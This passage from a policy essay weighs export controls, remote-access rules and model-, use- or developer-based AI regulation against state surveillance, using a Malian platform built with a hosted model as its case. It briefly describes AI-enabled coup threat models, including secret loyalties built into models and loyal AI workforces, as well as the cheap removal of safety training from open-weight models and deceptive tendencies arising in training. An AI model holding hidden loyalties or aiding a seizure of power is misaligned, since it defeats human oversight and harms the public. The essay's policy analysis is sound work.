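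This approach partly avoids the question of whether remote use is an export. The chip crosses a border, and BIS makes its shipment depend on who will use it. The same method would not work for a model on servers in Virginia, because there may be no shipment to attach a condition to. The rule also depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered. Sorting 10,000 social media posts takes very little computing power, so a small surveillance job would probably not use enough to count as significant.

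The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House approved it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. As of 30 July, a companion bill was awaiting a vote in the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this authority when it restricted Fable. The inference is reasonable, but Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

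The bill, *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The commerce secretary must also determine that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. A foreigner querying a hosted model could fit this definition if the model falls under export jurisdiction. BIS could then write narrow rules about particular customers and purposes, or another blanket rule like the one in June.

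In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner gave three examples of dangerous remote access, one of which was surveillance that undermines human rights through spyware, location tracking or biometric identification. But the sponsors mostly talked about Chinese access to chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* raises the concern that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the bill passes, BIS would still have to decide whether to regulate models and whether to include repression as a reason for controls.

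### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry took a different approach to remote access in the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026, which cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but the draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

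The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

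A Chinese company could therefore need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign government's data centre, but not to let that government query the same model on servers in China. Both arrangements may be almost equally useful to a surveillance agency that needs translation and sorting. The difference matters more to China, because hosting the model there lets the company keep the weights and cut the customer off later.

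The draft's treatment of access is easier to apply than the June order's, since a Chinese provider would not have to check the nationality of everyone who visits its website. It also protects Chinese companies' sales abroad. But it leaves a large gap as a control on misuse, and the exemption for public technology widens it. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

### Would anyone have needed a licence for the Mali platform?

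Lakana 360 resembles several products on the control lists. It searches records from phone companies, maps contacts and recognises voices. A French company that sold Mali the same platform as a finished product would very likely have needed a licence. If no entry on the lists covered the platform, the company would still have had to consider Article 5. The published evidence of abductions by Malian security services would have made the risk of repression hard to deny.

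The consultant apparently built the platform in Mali with help from a hosted general-purpose model. That changes the answer under almost every regime.

| Rule | What needs a licence | Why it probably missed the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entry on police software | Sending abroad a product specially designed to analyse phone records | Claude is a general-purpose tool, and the platform was built where it was used |
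| EU rule on unlisted items | Exporting a product specially designed for covert surveillance, if repression is a known risk | Claude was not designed for surveillance |
| US crime-control rules | Sending abroad police equipment such as voice-identification systems, and related software | Access to Claude is not such a product |
| US military intelligence rule | Supplying any item knowingly to covered agencies | Mali is not on the list of countries |
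| US model-weight rule of 2025 | Sending abroad the weights of very large closed models | The weights did not move, and BIS was not enforcing the rule |
| US order of June 2026 | Foreign access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The surveillance operators used other models |
| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | Supplying advanced chips for data centres with certain large customers | One programmer uses little computing power |
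| China's draft | Overseas deployment of restricted Chinese models | The hosted model was American |

The one serious argument for requiring a licence is that Claude's answers contained code, which travelled from Anthropic's servers to the consultant. If any of that code was specially designed to map suspects' contacts from phone company records, or to identify voices for the police, it might itself have been controlled software. Sending it to Mali would then be an export in the ordinary sense, regardless of whether remote access counts as one.

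The argument is weaker for most of the individual answers. A database query or a web form is ordinary code, even if the consultant later uses it in a surveillance platform, and much voice-recognition software is already public and therefore outside the American controls. A regulator would have to decide whether to classify the answers separately or together. The European Commission faces the same choice with court software and prefers to look at the combined system. That approach would be better here too, but it would require the developer to notice that hundreds of requests belonged to one product.

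A seller of a finished platform must negotiate with its customer, deliver the product and usually maintain it, so it has many chances to learn who the buyer is. Anthropic, by contrast, had a subscriber who asked for programming help. Even an end-use rule written for AI services would require a licence only once the developer knew, or should have known, about the intelligence service. By then Anthropic could ban the account under its own policy, as it did.

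Such a rule would still be useful against customers who don't hide. If a ministry with a record of jailing critics openly asked for a contract, a developer willing to sell would still need a government's permission. Officials could also use intelligence the developer doesn't have to warn it about a customer in an "is informed" letter. This would be a more natural use of such letters than the June order, because it would concern a particular buyer and purpose.

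None of these controls applies when a state uses a domestic model to monitor its own people. Chinese police who run Qwen on Chinese servers are not exporting anything, and neither is an American agency that uses an American model inside the United States to analyse Americans' location data. The American agency must still follow domestic surveillance law and any limits its supplier kept in the contract.

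## Should rules attach to the model, the developer or the use?

Many AI rules do not cover domestic surveillance because they were written to regulate something else. Policy writers disagree about whether rules should target harmful uses, the models themselves, or the few large companies that build the strongest models.

### The case for regulating use

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wants lawmakers to treat AI the way they treat computers. No single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable for it. He argues that rules on training burden developers without changing whether a fraudster who uses AI is guilty of fraud. He would rather train prosecutors and help agencies share information so they can enforce existing laws. He also says rules on development would hurt start-ups most. Perault works for a16z, a venture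 capital firm that invests in start-ups and so has a financial interest in his conclusion.

A better argument for use rules, which doesn't depend on who pays for compliance, is that harm can depend on context the model doesn't have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, while the harm is in the web page behind the link. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The same problem arises when an operator asks for accurate news summaries and adds the misleading context later.

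Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think a developer may reasonably block all nude images, since this would burden innocent users much less than blocking all emails would. By that test, a developer should not block translation or sorting to prevent surveillance.

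They would put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email filters, for example, stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. This works because the victim's email provider has reason to protect the victim. Surveillance has no equivalent defence, because there is no such intermediary between a police file and the person it describes. The nearest substitute is to limit the input data, for example by banning the purchase of location records.

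Use-triggered rules also need a use that regulators can recognise. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers developed many of their tools for AI that did one task. A regulator can inspect a system built to screen tenants far more easily than a chatbot that screens tenants and also does unrelated tasks, such as writing poems. Perault can reply that only the landlord's conduct matters under existing law. That is a good reply when someone can discover what the landlord did and the damage is limited enough for a court to remedy.

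### The case for regulating models

Punishment is not much use once a terrorist has released a pathogen. Supporters of model rules want to prevent such harms before a model is released, while the developer still controls it. For open-weight models, this is the last chance to act, because nobody can recall the copies and users can strip out their safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

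Model rules also affect few people directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Under its proposal, only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and it suggests making access to the newest chips depend on taking part. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers an approval system modelled on those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, in which developers make a safety case before development starts. American developers might object that licensing restricts free speech. The paper argues that the approval procedure has enough legal safeguards even if the First Amendment protects language models, though courts have not yet tested this argument.

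The main objection to attaching rules to the model is that nobody can test a model for everything. An essay in Fortune (2026) asks how a regulator could predict what a system will do with a tool that didn't exist when the system was certified, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that a developer can document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Compute thresholds have a further problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major regulation relies on the belief that ever larger initial training runs are the main source of new capabilities, and that recent events have undermined this belief.

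Supporters of model rules can reply that these rules only have to cover a short list of disasters. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, accordingly presents frontier rules as a complement to rules on use. It also warns that strict rules in the UK alone could deny people the technology's benefits without reducing global risks much. I find the supporters' argument convincing for biological weapons, where a test can detect dangerous knowledge, but it means that some other law has to deal with surveillance.

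### Regulating large developers as organisations

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both models and uses as the main trigger for frontier AI rules. They have two objections to use-triggered rules. First, some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, arise during training. Customers usually can't detect such a tendency and may be its victims, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible.

Second, use rules can burden far more people than model rules. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI "decisions" that could materially affect someone's access to a job or service. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, but they say the bill exempted small businesses as users, so the argument applies only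 to larger employers. They are still right that the bill defined "decisions" too broadly, though better drafting could fix that.

Their objection to model rules starts with OpenAI's release of o1 and o1-mini in September 2024. Many people had expected the company's next frontier model to be a huge one trained with far more computing power, but o1-mini was a small model that would almost certainly have fallen below California's proposed compute threshold. Within months, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in coding and mathematics. Dozens of such models working together could be as dangerous as one large model.

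Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might have a skilled AI agent with no secret information about pathogens and a weaker model that has such information, and combining them would create the danger. A spy might also steal a valuable training method from a company whose released models are all harmless.

For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators supervise the company, as they do with banks. They argue that a drug normally stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Supervision would also avoid disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers that spend enough to be covered could report regularly on any dangerous capability they had found in any system. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between light duties, such as disclosure, and oversight as strict as that of nuclear plants.

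A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, the trick would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to many smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to it. This spread may have begun, as *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says some open-weight models are closing in on frontier systems in cyber tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also focuses on companies but defines frontier AI by capability, which would help with a small developer that built a strong model cheaply. However, a law using this definition would again give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

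Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. I don't think this counts much against the proposal, which predates the job and would cover OpenAI.

### Whether developer rules would reach surveillance

As written, the proposal doesn't include surveillance. Ball and Ramakrishnan list dangers such as deception, cyberattack and biological weapons, and observe that many foreseeable misuses of AI are already illegal. Identity fraud, one of their examples, is illegal, but a government's surveillance of its own citizens is often legal where it happens. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Ball discussed how American agencies can analyse purchased data without the law counting this as surveillance, and how frontier AI removes the need to pay an expert to do the analysis.

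Rules that attach to the developer could address surveillance more easily than a capability threshold could, because the duties need not depend on any particular model. A statute could require every covered developer to report its government customers, what their contracts allow, and how it investigates misuse. Those duties would apply to Anthropic's Haiku as much as to Mythos, so they would cover the ordinary models that surveillance operators used.

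But a supervisor could learn only what the developer knows. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts on Claude Gov, so a report on that contract would have described its terms and little else. The rule would also miss a small surveillance vendor that builds on someone else's model. A separate rule would have to require developers to check such vendors, and developers could not check vendors that use downloaded models.

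### Two layers of law

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that frontier law should cover catastrophic risks, and that a second layer of law, with rules on how people use a system, should cover discrimination, surveillance and data misuse. Maldonado worries that a frontier law covering everything would stop being a special regime for exceptional dangers.

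The essay cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

The division makes sense, since an expert in testing models for pathogen knowledge isn't especially qualified to judge a police contract. But the second layer, the rules on use, has to exist. Maldonado's examples include Colorado's law on automated decisions, whose 2024 text did not list policing. Federal rules on high-impact AI exclude national security systems. If an intelligence agency secretly profiles someone, that person could therefore fall outside both layers, and a better definition of "frontier" would not help them.

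Maldonado also suggests that the two kinds of law refer to each other where appropriate. For example, a frontier statute could require a developer to tell a privacy regulator about any large contract to analyse personal data for a government. The regulator would then learn of a programme it might otherwise never hear about, and the developer would not have to decide whether the contract was acceptable.

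### Can anyone observe use without monitoring everyone?

In 2024, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that rules on the use of a technology are often much broader than rules on the technology itself. Zvi Mowshowitz went further, writing that rules on use require checks on everyone's use of everything and lead naturally to "universal surveillance".

Ball (2024), in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, answered that they had confused regulating use with regulating conduct. The EU bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, with some exceptions, although a person may lawfully guess a colleague's mood. Ball would regulate the underlying conduct, so that the law treats fraud the same way whatever tool the offender used. Hammond agreed about the EU but replied that conduct rules are still broader than compute thresholds and don't address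 the case for using thresholds to decide which laboratories to oversee.

Laws on conduct can be enforced without constant monitoring because victims and witnesses usually report offences. But people under secret surveillance don't know they have anything to report. As a partial solution, Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report on it. They point out that misuse is much easier to judge from an account's hundreds of requests than from a single request.

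Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a surveillance operator, and each request is 2% more likely to come from such an operator than from an innocent customer. If each of the 400 requests needed to sort the earlier example's 10,000 posts were independent evidence, the odds that the account belonged to an operator would rise to

1/9,999 × 1.02⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.28

which is a probability of about 22%. That is enough to justify a closer look but not a ban. In practice, 400 nearly identical requests are mostly the same evidence repeated, so the true figure would be lower. An investigator would learn more from a different kind of clue, such as a payment from a ministry.

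Mowshowitz's worry is therefore partly justified. To catch people who read other people's messages, a company has to scan many innocent customers' requests. Developers of hosted models already do this, so the practical question is who else sees the results. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to inform the US government of malicious activity involving its models. Such reports may help stop a foreign hacker, but they do little to protect people from the agencies that receive them.

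### Can a government limit its own use?

Perault's approach relies on prosecutors, who may work for the same government as the agency under suspicion. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, mortgage applications and other records that the government holds lawfully. The system finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably discover thousands of real crimes. A government could then investigate its opponents and ignore its friends, and each defendant would find it very hard to prove that the choice was political.

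Human employees currently limit this kind of abuse, because some will refuse an order or carry it out slowly. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research group Forethought, cites South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. An AI system built to obey might not refuse such orders. Forethought also doubts that companies can limit abuse in the employees' place, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

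The Pentagon answers that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the government may do. That is a good argument for democratic control, but the public has little control over programmes and contracts it can't see. Goodwin and Salem (2026) warn in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that dependence on private AI moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, without public input.

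Distrust of government is another reason for caution about model rules. An official who can refuse permission to train or release a model can use that power to pressure a developer over unrelated matters. RUSI criticises a June 2026 White House order, which set up voluntary government previews of certain new models, for using a classified threshold to determine which models qualify. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, but a published statute sets out its powers, so a developer can at least check whether officials have exceeded them.

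### Would broader rules lose focus?

Meta defends a short list of risks much as Anthropic does, as a way to avoid "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks" (Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). But unlawful surveillance is not just theoretical, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the prominent risks that get less emphasis because existing frameworks focus on a subset of areas.

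Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* makes a political version of the argument. Leicht thinks political support for AI rules is limited and should go toward rules for developers and rules on who controls computing power, data and models. Rules written one harm at a time would, in Leicht's view, place too many restrictions on a general technology and still miss its effects on society as a whole. Leicht accepts that this approach will allow some preventable harms, including scams and easier crime.

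The trade-off may be reasonable for scams, since victims can complain and legislators can respond later. It is riskier for political surveillance, which can weaken the journalists and opposition parties who would demand a response. The competition for attention is also weaker than it looks, because a law against buying location data needs no new model tests and takes no engineers away from biosecurity. It does need time in Congress, but Forethought points out that Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and that adding such rules to those bills is easier than passing a separate law.

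### Thresholds for surveillance or seizing power

Several proposals would combine capability and use. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists deployment context, computing power and capability as possible elements of a legal definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that a threshold could be based on the number of a model's commercial users, if the aim is to find models on which many businesses depend. Neither approach would single out surveillance unless the definition named it.

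A capability threshold is poorly suited to surveillance, which needs only ordinary skills, but is more promising for preventing seizures of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* looks at systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. With such systems, a small group could build an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders, build secret loyalties into a model, or keep the best capabilities for itself. Few innocent customers need superhuman military planning, so a developer could restrict it with much less harm than restricting translation would cause.

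Under today's frameworks, the developer would enforce the threshold. That might work well against a rebel officer trying to buy access, but Forethought considers leaders of AI projects and heads of state, who control the framework and the regulator, among the most likely plotters. It therefore also wants terms of service and the documents that specify a model's behaviour to prohibit helping with coups. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, to make it harder for one disloyal model to control everything. None of these measures would stop a government from using ordinary models to weaken its opponents over ten years.

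### Customer checks and tiers of access

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power should have to find out who their customers are, as banks do. The aim was to give governments early warning of new AI capabilities and close loopholes in export controls. Developers could apply the same idea to models by asking for a payment card for a basic model, identity documents for a more capable one, and proof of intended use for the most capable.

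Developers and cloud companies would carry out the checks, and a regulator could fine careless ones. The checks would hinder a fake think tank or a hacker with a stolen card. They would not have stopped Mali's consultant, who used an ordinary model and could have shown a genuine identity card. An interior ministry could also pass every identity check without lying.

These checks become stricter as the model improves, but for surveillance they should also become stricter with the customer's power and data. A police force that wants to process a million people's messages should face more questions than a student, even if both use the cheapest model. A developer could ask those questions before signing a large contract. A small account that splits its work would still avoid them, and so could a customer who downloads a model.

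*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* tries to include purpose from the start. In its lowest tier, for learning, anyone can download models anonymously. Users in the middle tier, for research and development, register and accept conditions that tighten with capability. Only vetted organisations can reach the top tier, where the provider logs all use. A system's tier is

*T* = max{*T*(capability), *T*(autonomy), *T*(domain), *T*(usage and safety)}

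so one high rating is enough to put it in a high tier. A declared purpose can raise the tier but can't lower it below what the model's capability requires, which stops a developer from calling a dangerous model educational.

Toh and Jain's proposal would have an independent body certify the tiers. It lists defence, critical infrastructure and mass communication among the high-consequence domains, but not policing. A small model that can sort posts could therefore stay in the lowest tier, where it allows even anonymous use. Adding policing to the list would help with products that companies sell openly to police forces, but not with an agency that downloaded a learning model and told nobody what it was for.

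Tiers also give power to whoever assigns them. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* praises Anthropic's early release of Mythos to organisations that defend important systems, but objects that a few private companies then decide who can prepare for an attack. RUSI asks for published criteria and some recourse for those refused access. An appeals process would be a modest improvement, since it would let a small hospital challenge a refusal without giving everyone access.

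### A vote in Congress before deployment

O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to addressing domestic surveillance by the state. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions, and ban certain kinds of AI from them by default. To deploy a system, the president would send Congress a description of it, with test results, safeguards, permitted users and purposes. Congress could then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law to authorise that deployment, perhaps with an expiry date.

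The trigger depends on both the use and the type of system. Congress would give advance approval to narrow AI tools and to testing, so the requirement would mainly affect general systems that could replace many officials. It would not depend on a model's biology score or the number of operations used to train it. A modest language model that analysed purchased data for domestic intelligence could need approval, unless the agency persuaded everyone that it was a narrow tool.

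O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical expertise, and proposes a new research office to advise both parties. A slow Congress would delay useful systems as well as abusive ones. But I think delay is often the safer mistake here, because an agency that has to wait can keep using its current methods, while a profile of millions of people is hard to undo.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and vendors who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The threat to vendors matters because an agency without its own model would need a company willing to break the law. But federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon federal crimes. The scheme would be weakest against a president who kept the programme secret or had a loyal majority in Congress. It also would not bind state police or foreign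 governments.

Congress would be more likely to discover a violation if it did not depend on the executive branch for evidence. Forethought proposes that agencies keep complete logs of their AI use as federal records, with automatic warnings to a court or congressional committee when something looks suspicious. It also proposes letting whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress. An agency could still switch off its logging, but someone would have to give that order, and a colleague could report it.
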